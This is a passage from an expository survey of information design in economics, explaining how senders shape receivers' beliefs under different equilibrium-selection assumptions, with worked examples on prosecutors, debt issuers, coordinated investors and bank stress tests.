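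Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, apply these ideas to a sender who can choose any experiment but already knows the state. In one version of their example, a judge acquits if he thinks the probability of guilt is below 1/3, imposes 20 years if it is at least 1/3 but below 2/3, and imposes 30 years if it is at least 2/3. The defendant is guilty with probability 1/6, and the prosecutor's payoff is the length of the sentence in decades. The prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty when she chooses the investigation.

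| Investigation | Judge's belief after an incriminating report | Her payoff if he is guilty | Her payoff if he is innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 1/3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Strict | 2/3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Fully revealing | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

A prosecutor who did not know whether the defendant was guilty would choose the lenient investigation. So would a prosecutor who knew he was innocent, but one who knew he was guilty would prefer a strict or fully revealing investigation.

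Every row is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because the judge may now take any unexpected investigation as a sign that the prosecutor knows the defendant is innocent, and may then disregard even a result that proves guilt. Such beliefs support an equilibrium in which the prosecutor never wins a conviction, however strong her case.

Koessler and Skreta narrow the range by ruling out plans to which some types could credibly object. A plan is *interim optimal* if no alternative makes a group of types better off when the receiver believes that only members of that group would propose it. The lenient investigation is not interim optimal, because a prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty could propose to reveal everything and get 3 instead of 2. The strict and fully revealing investigations are both interim optimal. Koessler and Skreta prove that an interim-optimal plan always exists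 and that every such plan is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

The definition of an interim-optimal plan assumes that when a type considers an alternative, the receiver chooses whichever of his optimal responses she likes best. In this example, that power to select lowers the sender's average payoff, because the type with a strong case uses it against the plan that is best on average across types. The sender's average payoff in an interim-optimal plan is at most 0.75, compared with 1 if she could settle on the lenient investigation before learning her type.

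Private information does no such harm if the judge can only acquit or impose 20 years. The lenient investigation then gives a prosecutor with a guilty defendant the most she could get, so she has no reason to deviate from it. Koessler and Skreta show that this holds whenever there is a single receiver with two actions and the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, as in the original prosecutor's game. But revealing everything is also interim optimal in these games, so we still have to choose between equilibria to conclude that she gets the commitment payoff.

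In other games, no equilibrium gives an informed sender what she could get by choosing an experiment before learning the state. Suppose the state is "high" with probability 3/4 and the receiver chooses between A and B. He wants to choose B when the state is high and A when it is low. The sender gets 3 from A when the state is high, 1 from B when it is low, and otherwise nothing. Her best experiment gives her 1 when the state is high and 0 when it is low, an average of 0.75. If she already knows the state, however, she gains in at least one of the two states by switching to an experiment that reveals nothing. If the receiver responds to that experiment with A more than a third of the time, she gains when the state is high. Otherwise, she gains when it is low.

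The inscrutability principle also has limits. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, considers a company that has a private hint about whether its drug works and must pay for a public trial. The trial cannot report the hint, so the company's choice of trial may be the only way to convey it. Under D1, a stricter relative of the Intuitive Criterion, the types separate if good news is not much more expensive to produce than bad news. All but the least confident then run more informative trials than they would if their hints were public, to deter imitators. If good news is expensive enough, a confident company finds an informative trial especially costly, and the types may pool on the same trial. The regulator can then learn less than he would from a company with no hint.

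### Committing before learning her type

These difficulties disappear if the sender chooses her whole strategy before she learns her type. In *Signaling with Commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025) study a sender who publicly commits to a rule for how she will act in each state, where her actions may be costly. She has no type yet when she chooses the rule, so she can rank all the outcomes by a single average payoff, and her choice reveals no private information. A worker in this position would commit to getting no schooling, whatever the share of able workers, and the employer could not read her rule as a sign of low ability.

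Their main example is an organisation that handles complaints. Its payoff is 1 if it dismisses a complaint and 0 if it provides a remedy, and it loses some amount less than 1 if outsiders retaliate. They retaliate after a dismissal unless they are sufficiently confident that the complaint was invalid. Suppose 60 per cent of complaints are invalid, outsiders require 80 per cent confidence, and the organisation loses 0.6 if they retaliate.

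Without commitment, the organisation dismisses every complaint, since even a dismissal followed by retaliation gives it a payoff of 0.4. With commitment, it can promise to remedy 62.5 per cent of valid complaints. Of every 100 complaints, it then remedies 25 and dismisses 75, of which 60 are invalid. Because exactly 80 per cent of the dismissed complaints are invalid, outsiders do not retaliate, and the organisation's average payoff is 0.75.

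The rule gives the organisation 1 when a complaint is invalid but only 0.375 when it is valid, slightly less than the 0.4 it would get without commitment. An organisation that already knew the complaint was valid would therefore not choose this rule. Here the organisation chooses before it learns whether the complaint is valid, so this conflict between its two types does not arise. Outsiders are still indifferent at exactly 80 per cent, so, as in the earlier sections, we need an assumption about how they break the tie.

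A sender can bind herself either before or after she learns her type, but the steering argument is much easier to state if she commits before, because only then is it clear what she would steer towards.

### Hidden commitment power

A sender may also have private information about how firmly she is committed. In the central bank example, everyone knew the bank's credibility. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) studies the case where only the principal knows how tempted she will be to break her word.

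In Li's example, an issuer borrows from an investor. She offers an interest rate r, and he chooses how much to invest, i. The investment brings her 2i and costs him i + i²/2. She then owes him i + ri. If she defaults, a court gives him her endowment instead. A larger endowment makes default less attractive and so gives her more commitment power.

If the investor expects repayment, his profit is ri − i²/2, so he invests i = r. The issuer then gets r − r², which is highest at a rate of 0.5, where she owes 0.75. With an endowment of 1, she would rather pay than lose it, so her promise is credible and she gets 0.25. If her endowment is only 0.39, she would default on a debt of 0.75. The highest rate she can credibly offer is then 0.3, at which she owes exactly 0.39 and gets 0.21.

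Now suppose only the issuer knows her endowment. The two types can't make the same offers as before, because if the investor took an offer of 0.5 as a sign of the larger endowment, he would invest 0.5, and the issuer with 0.39 would imitate the offer, default, and get 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. Li proves that in every equilibrium that survives the Intuitive Criterion, all types get what the type with the least commitment power would get if her type were known. Here both types offer 0.3 and get 0.21, even if almost all issuers have an endowment of 1.

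Other equilibria can be much better. Suppose 99 per cent of issuers have the larger endowment, and every issuer offers 0.5. The investor allows for the few who will default and invests 0.485. This is an equilibrium if he treats any other offer as a sign of the smaller endowment.

| | Issuer with 0.39 | Issuer with 1 | Investor, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowments known | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
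| Hidden, everyone offers 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Hidden, everyone offers 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Both types and the investor prefer an offer of 0.5 to one of 0.3, but the Intuitive Criterion rejects the equilibrium at 0.5. If an issuer unexpectedly offered 0.48, the investor would invest at most 0.48. An issuer who plans to default cares only about the size of the investment, so she can only lose from the change. An issuer who plans to repay would accept a slightly smaller investment in return for a lower rate, and her payoff would rise from 0.2425 to 0.2496. The investor must therefore conclude that the offer comes from the issuer with the larger endowment, and the equilibrium breaks down.

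No such argument rules out the equilibrium at 0.3. The issuer with the smaller endowment gains at least as much as the other from any change that makes the investor invest more, so the investor can always attribute an unexpected offer to her. Li notes that the Intuitive Criterion selects the equilibrium payoff that every type of principal likes least. This standard refinement therefore has the same effect here as adversarial selection.

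Li calls the Intuitive Criterion one of the weakest standard refinements and shows that several stricter ones give the same payoffs. But the stricter ones use the same reasoning about unexpected messages, so Stiglitz's objection applies to them too. The test of Mailath and colleagues compares whole equilibria and gives a different result, in which the equilibrium at 0.5 defeats the one at 0.3. Both types prefer the equilibrium at 0.5, and neither offers 0.5 in the equilibrium at 0.3. If the investor took an offer of 0.5 to come from both types, he would invest 0.485, and the equilibrium at 0.3 would no longer hold.

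Research that selects equilibria for the principal's benefit has reached the opposite conclusion about hidden commitment power. Li cites work by Halac, by Li and Matouschek, and by Fahn and Klein, in which a principal's private information about her commitment does affect the best contract. Those papers select either the principal's best equilibrium or a Pareto-efficient one. They also study repeated relationships, in which the value of the future helps to keep promises credible. Li therefore attributes the difference to either the repetition or the selection, without claiming to know which. The debt example suggests that selection alone could be enough, since its conclusion depends on which equilibrium the players reach even though it has no repetition.

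The choice of equilibrium also affects practical advice. Under the Intuitive Criterion, an issuer with an endowment of 1 would gain 0.04 from a credit rating that proved her endowment. She would gain less than 0.01 if the players would otherwise reach the equilibrium at 0.5. Under the Intuitive Criterion, a rating that grouped issuers into bands would let each issuer borrow only on the terms that suit the weakest in her band.

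## Several receivers who must coordinate

When several receivers each want to act only if the others do, a receiver who follows the sender's suggestion alone may lose a good deal. Steering them is therefore a much stronger power than deciding how one receiver breaks a tie, because each must believe that the sender has persuaded the others. The sender still needs this power after a small change in payoffs or evidence.

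### An investment game

Bergemann and Morris show how much can depend on this power in a game between two investors. The state is good with probability 0.1 and otherwise bad. One investor, the insider, knows the state, and the other, the outsider, does not. A designer controls any further information and wants them to invest. With the gain from joint investment set at 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Insider | Outsider |
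|---|---|---|
| Both invest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the insider invests, good state | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the insider invests, bad state | −1 | 0 |
| Only the outsider invests | 0 | −1 |
| Neither invests | 0 | 0 |

If the designer can pick the equilibrium, she does not need to tell the investors anything. It is an equilibrium for both to always invest, because each gets 0.5 by investing and would get 0 by staying out.

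In another equilibrium, the insider invests only in the good state and the outsider never invests. If the outsider invested, his expected payoff would be 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.85. The insider would lose 1 by investing in the bad state. In each equilibrium, both investors strictly prefer their actions to the alternative, and changing any one payoff by less than 0.5 would leave both equilibria in place. With one receiver, by contrast, if payoffs were drawn at random, the sender would almost never have more than one equilibrium payoff.

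The designer's favourite outcome doesn't require commitment, since she has nothing to announce. If she can commit to an experiment but cannot pick the equilibrium, she has to use information to rule out the bad equilibrium.

### A chain of beliefs

Suppose the sender expects the worst equilibrium. The outsider is willing to invest if he thinks the insider will invest with probability at least 2/3, because he gains 0.5 if the insider invests and loses 1 if the insider doesn't. In the bad state, the insider also needs to think the outsider will invest with probability at least 2/3.

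The designer could publicly announce "invest" every time the state is good and with probability 1/18 when it is bad. Of all cases, 10 per cent are then good states with the announcement and 5 per cent are bad states with it. On hearing it, the outsider thinks the state is good with probability 2/3, and he knows that the insider always invests in the good state. If the designer makes the announcement slightly less often in the bad state, the outsider strictly prefers to invest when he hears it. The insider can work this out, so after the announcement he invests in the bad state too. Both invest with probability close to 0.15.

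Private messages do better because the insider doesn't have to be certain that the outsider will invest. The designer draws a numbered case and tells each investor only that it is one of two numbers:

| Case | State | Probability | Insider learns | Outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.100 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | Bad | 0.049 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Bad | 0.024 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | Bad | 0.012 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
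| 5, 6, … | Bad | 0.49 times the one before | and so on | and so on |
| No number | Bad | 0.804 | No number | No number |

An investor who hears two numbers gives the lower one a probability of 1/1.49, or 67.1 per cent, which is just above 2/3. The reasoning then runs as follows:

1. In case 1, the insider knows that the state is good and invests whatever the outsider does.
2. An outsider who hears "1 or 2" thinks case 1 is 67.1 per cent likely. The insider invests in that case, so the outsider invests too, even if he expects the insider to stay out in case 2.
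3. An insider who hears "2 or 3" knows that the state is bad. But he thinks case 2 is 67.1 per cent likely, and in that case the outsider has heard "1 or 2" and will invest. The insider therefore invests.
4. An outsider who hears "3 or 4" can rely on the insider who hears "2 or 3", and the argument continues in this way through every number.

Each step relies only on the earlier steps, so investing is the only *rationalisable* action in every numbered case, meaning the only one left after we repeatedly discard actions that cannot be a best response to the actions that remain. In every equilibrium, both investors therefore invest in all the numbered cases, so both invest with probability at least 0.196.

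To keep the investors' confidence above 2/3, each case must be less than half as likely as the one before, so the total probability can approach 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2 but not reach it. The public announcement gives only the first two terms of this sum. In general, if the good state has a small probability ε and joint investment gives each investor x < 1, the limit is ε/(1 − x). Bergemann and Morris use earlier results by Kajii and Morris to show that no other information could do better. If x is above 1, an investor needs less than even odds that the other will invest, so each case can be more likely than the one before, and the designer can get both to invest with probability 1.

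The designer loses nothing by being cautious in this game, because investors who would have played her favourite equilibrium anyway can still invest when they hear no number. The chain guarantees her almost 0.2 and still allows a payoff of 1, whereas silence does not guarantee any joint investment.

### Why recommendations are not enough

If the designer could pick the equilibrium, she could replace every message that leads to investment with the single word "invest". Under adversarial selection, this would break the chain. She would recommend investment in 19.6 per cent of cases, and the state would be good in only about half of those. If the outsider expected the insider to invest only in the good state, he would expect to lose about 0.24 by following the recommendation. He would stay out, and the insider would then be right to stay out in the bad state.

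The numbers prevent this by separating the people who need one step of reasoning from those who need many. The good state alone gives an outsider who hears "1 or 2" enough reason to take the first step. If he hears the same word as everyone else, he no longer has enough reason to take it, so nobody can rely on him for the next step.

The insider who hears "2 or 3" and the one who hears "4 or 5" both know that the state is bad. They differ only in what they believe about the outsider's beliefs. A person's *belief hierarchy* consists of his beliefs about the state, about others' beliefs, about others' beliefs about his own, and so on.

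Mathevet, Perego and Taneva work directly with these hierarchies, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow work with the posteriors of a single receiver. They show that the designer can solve her problem in two stages. She first finds the best private information to add for each belief that everyone might share after a public announcement. She then chooses the public announcement by concavification, using the payoffs from the first stage. The method works whether the receivers play her best equilibrium or her worst.

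### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues find a simpler test, called *sequential obedience*, for games in which each player has two actions and finds the higher one more attractive when others choose it. In this test, the designer approaches the players one at a time, in a random order that may depend on the state, and advises them to take the higher action. Each player, who doesn't know his own place in the order, must strictly prefer to follow the advice if he expects only those approached before him to follow it.

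In their example, good and bad states are equally likely. Investing costs one player 7 and the other 8. Each investor gets 3 if the other invests too, and another 9 if the state is good. A designer who wants as many players as possible to invest, and who can pick the equilibrium, always recommends investment to the low-cost player. She recommends it to the high-cost player in every good state and in four-fifths of bad ones. On average, 1.9 players invest. But the same recommendations also support an equilibrium in which nobody invests. Neither player is close to indifferent there, because following a recommendation to invest alone would lose the low-cost player 2.5 on average and the high-cost player 3.

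To guard against this, the designer can get both to invest in all good states and almost half of the bad ones. Out of every 12 cases, the limiting plan is:

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost player approached first | 2 | 4 |
| High-cost player approached first | 1 | 2 |
| Neither approached | 3 | 0 |

When the designer approaches the low-cost player first, he must assume that he will invest alone, which gives him −7 in a bad state and 2 in a good one. When he is second, he gets −4 in a bad state and 5 in a good one. His total over the nine cases is 2 × (−7) + 4 × 2 + 1 × (−4) + 2 × 5 = 0. The high-cost player's total is also 0. If the designer approaches them slightly less often in bad states, both totals become positive and the plan passes the test.

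The sender draws a random number and sends each player that number plus his place in the order, without approaching them in turn. A player who receives a 7 can't tell whether he is first or second, but he knows that anyone ahead of him received a 6. She sends the number 1 almost only in good states, so a player who receives it invests whatever the other player does. As in the game with the insider, this starts a chain that makes everyone with a number invest.

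Morris and colleagues also prove that the test is necessary. They consider any information that produces investment even in the worst equilibrium. If nobody invests at first and players switch whenever investing is strictly better for them, the order in which they switch satisfies sequential obedience.

In this example, the designer's problem is the same as persuading one imaginary receiver. If the players switch to investing one after the other, their gains add up to 6 in a good state and −12 in a bad one, whoever goes first. A receiver with those payoffs would invest if he thought the state was good with probability at least 2/3. The designer's best plan therefore has the players invest in all the good states and half as many bad ones, just as the prosecutor mixes innocent defendants with guilty ones.

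This method works in many games where the total gain does not depend on the order, provided that the players are not too different and the designer does not strongly favour some over others. Her best plan then has *perfect coordination*, which means that everyone takes the same action, even when their costs differ. Under favourable selection, she gets the low-cost player to invest alone in some bad states, because he is more willing to invest than he needs to be. She does better to use that willingness to reassure the other player when selection is adversarial.

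The plan depends on the players keeping their messages to themselves. If they might share them, Morris and colleagues show that a designer who fears the worst can do no better than a public announcement. The announcement must then make the low-cost player willing to invest alone, which requires a probability of 7/9 that the state is good. These are the average numbers of investors she can reach or approach:

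| | Public announcement | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Her favourite equilibrium | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Her least favourite equilibrium | 1.29 | 1.50 |

The private messages can be simpler when there are many similar players. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that the designer can then use a *global game*, in which each player privately receives a slightly noisy measurement of the state.

### Stress tests

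Regulators test banks partly to prevent runs, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a regulator who does not trust investors to coordinate in her favour. In their model, a bank has strength θ and survives if the share of investors who fund it exceeds 1 − θ. A bank with θ ≤ 0 always fails, and one with θ > 1 always survives. Between these values, survival depends on how many investors fund the bank.

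A simplified version in which investors have no information of their own shows why the regulator's fear changes the test. Suppose strength is evenly spread between −0.5 and 1.5, and an investor gains 1 by funding a bank that survives and loses 1 by funding one that fails. A regulator who can pick the equilibrium passes every bank with strength above 0. Investors fund them all, and 75 per cent of banks survive.

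But only a third of these banks could survive without funding. If each investor expects the others to stay away, he stays away too, and only 25 per cent of all banks survive. Publishing each bank's exact strength gives the same worst case. If the regulator instead sets the pass mark just above 0.5, more than half of the banks that pass would survive without funding, so each investor funds them whatever he expects the others to do. Almost 50 per cent of all banks then survive in every equilibrium. Banks with strength between 0.5 and 1 survive only because investors can't distinguish them from stronger ones.

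Investors in the full model have private information, so it is harder for the regulator to predict what they will conclude from a pass. Inostroza and Pavan prove that her best policy still leads all investors to take the same action. Each investor knows what the others will do but not why. Some fund the bank because their own information makes it attractive whatever everyone else does. Others fund it because they can work out that enough people will. Revealing which banks need this second kind of support would weaken it.

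A pass-or-fail test is always enough if the regulator trusts investors to follow her advice. If she does not, Inostroza and Pavan find that it is enough when her announcement never changes which investors are more optimistic than others. Otherwise, she may save more banks by releasing details that change who is most optimistic. Her best test may fail some banks that are stronger than others it passes, because this makes it harder for investors to agree on how strong a bank is. This can happen when she cares only about whether a bank survives, not how strong it is.

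### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Inostroza and Pavan justify their assumption by noting that policymakers worried about bank runs do not usually trust the market. This is a reason for caution, since a failed bank can do far more damage than an overly strict test, but it is not evidence that investors will run whenever running is an equilibrium.

In some settings, though, the designer's worst equilibrium is also a reasonable prediction. Morris and colleagues cite an argument by Russell Cooper that people keep to what they did in the past unless changing is the only rationalisable choice. If nobody has yet adopted a new technology, this favours the equilibrium in which nobody does. They also cite contracts discussed by Segal in which the principal's worst equilibrium is the best one for the agents. Agents who are good at coordinating would then be more likely to choose it.

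When the receivers share the sender's interest in the good equilibrium, the worst case is harder to defend as a prediction. In the experiments described earlier, most pairs hunted stag when an outsider recommended it. Information can also help without ruling out the bad equilibrium. Liu and Riyanto find in *Information transparency and equilibrium selection in coordination games* that people choose the action with the higher joint payoff more often when they know how the experimenters derived the payoffs.

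Worst-case selection can also make a question trivial. Bergemann and Morris describe work by Gabriel Carroll on how badly information can harm trade between a buyer and a seller. If Carroll had assumed the worst equilibrium, the answer would always have been no trade. He instead assumed the best equilibrium and looked for the information that would make even that one inefficient.

The risk of a bad equilibrium arises because receivers want to match one another, not merely because there are many of them. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* studies very large groups and identifies a class of games with a single equilibrium outcome for any information the designer provides. One example is a game in which drivers prefer less crowded roads. If everyone expects others to take one road, each driver has a reason to choose another, so the expectation is not self-fulfilling.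 In such games, plain recommendations work even if the designer has no power to select the equilibrium.

Time can help the designer even when people want to match each other. In *Informational Puts*, members of a large population can revise their actions at random moments, and everyone can see how many are choosing the designer's preferred action. She stays silent while enough of them do. If the number falls too far, she releases a public signal that will probably make everyone slightly more optimistic but may make them much more pessimistic. A player who is thinking of switching away from her preferred action therefore expects that those who revise after him will probably switch back to it, which gives him a reason to stay.

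The designer can plan a series of such signals so that the only equilibrium is the best outcome she could hope for. The result requires that the players be alike and that, in some state, her preferred action be best for each player whatever the others do. She has no reason to depart from the plan when the time comes to release a signal, so she doesn't need to commit to the whole series in advance. Her power to select the equilibrium here comes from her continuing control of information.

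### Risk dominance as a middle course

*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) allows for rules that select equilibria between the designer's best and her worst. Ebert and colleagues propose a specific rule for players who "are neither perfectly obedient nor uncompromisingly rebellious". Their players follow a recommendation to play the equilibrium that is best for both, but only if it is also *risk-dominant*.

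Risk dominance compares what players would lose by leaving each equilibrium on their own. For two players with two actions each, we multiply the two players' losses, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In Aumann's stag hunt, a player loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 7 by leaving the rabbit equilibrium, so hunting rabbits is risk-dominant.

In the game that Ebert and colleagues study, the safe action pays ℓ whatever the other player does. The risky action pays r if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Joint risk-taking is risk-dominant if the expected value of r is at least twice that of ℓ. Their example has three states:

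| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both take the risk (r) | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Safe action (ℓ) | 5.5 | 0 | 2 |
| r − 2ℓ | −2 | 4 | −1 |

Without further information, r averages 6.2, which is less than 6.7, twice the average of ℓ. Both players therefore play safe. If the designer reveals the state, the players take the risk only in state 2, which has probability 0.2.

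She does better by combining states. State 2 contributes a surplus of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Adding all of state 3 uses 0.3 of it, and the remaining 0.5 covers half of state 1. If she recommends the risky action in exactly these cases, it is only just risk-dominant, and both players take it with probability 0.75. A designer maximising the players' payoffs would instead combine state 2 with four-fifths of state 1. The players would then take the risk less often, with probability 0.6, but earn 5.55 on average instead of 5.33.

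A designer who could pick the equilibrium would get both players to take the risk every time. In the worst equilibrium, they would never take it, whatever information she gave them, because the safe action is always at least as good for a player who expects the other to play safe.

This worst case depends on a tie in state 2, where both actions give a player 0 if the other player plays safe. If the safe action gave −0.01 instead, the risky action would be strictly better in that state whatever the other player did. Private messages could then start a chain like the one described above, and the theorem of Morris and colleagues implies that both players would choose the risky action with a probability of about 0.75 even in the worst equilibrium.

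The figures are almost the same because both problems depend on the average of r − 2ℓ. Similarly, in the example with costs of 7 and 8, the designer can get 1.5 investors on average whether the players follow risk dominance or play her worst equilibrium. A public announcement is enough under risk dominance, while worst-case selection requires carefully designed private messages that nobody shares. Worst-case selection may therefore give the same answer as a less pessimistic rule, as long as private messages are possible and some state can start the chain.

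Ebert and colleagues report that, on balance, experiments support risk dominance. But it is only a rough guide once people can talk, since most of the pairs in Barcelona chose stag after a single message. The rule also selects an equilibrium regardless of whose favourite it is, so it gives the designer no special influence.

### Choosing an assumption

Favourable selection is reasonable when the players already play the designer's preferred equilibrium, or when they would gain from it and can easily reassure one another. Risk dominance suits cases where players share an interest in the good outcome but would each lose by trying for it alone, such as two firms deciding whether to adopt a common standard. Worst-case selection suits bank runs and currency crises, where failure does serious harm, and cases where the players would be better off resisting the designer.

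Many decisions fall between these cases, and the designer can then compare what each plan would bring. In the example with costs of 7 and 8, simple recommendations bring 1.9 investors on average if the players follow them and none if they play the worst equilibrium. The cautious plan brings almost 1.5 in either case. If the players are sure to do one or the other, she should rely on simple recommendations only if she thinks they are at least 79 per cent likely to follow them.
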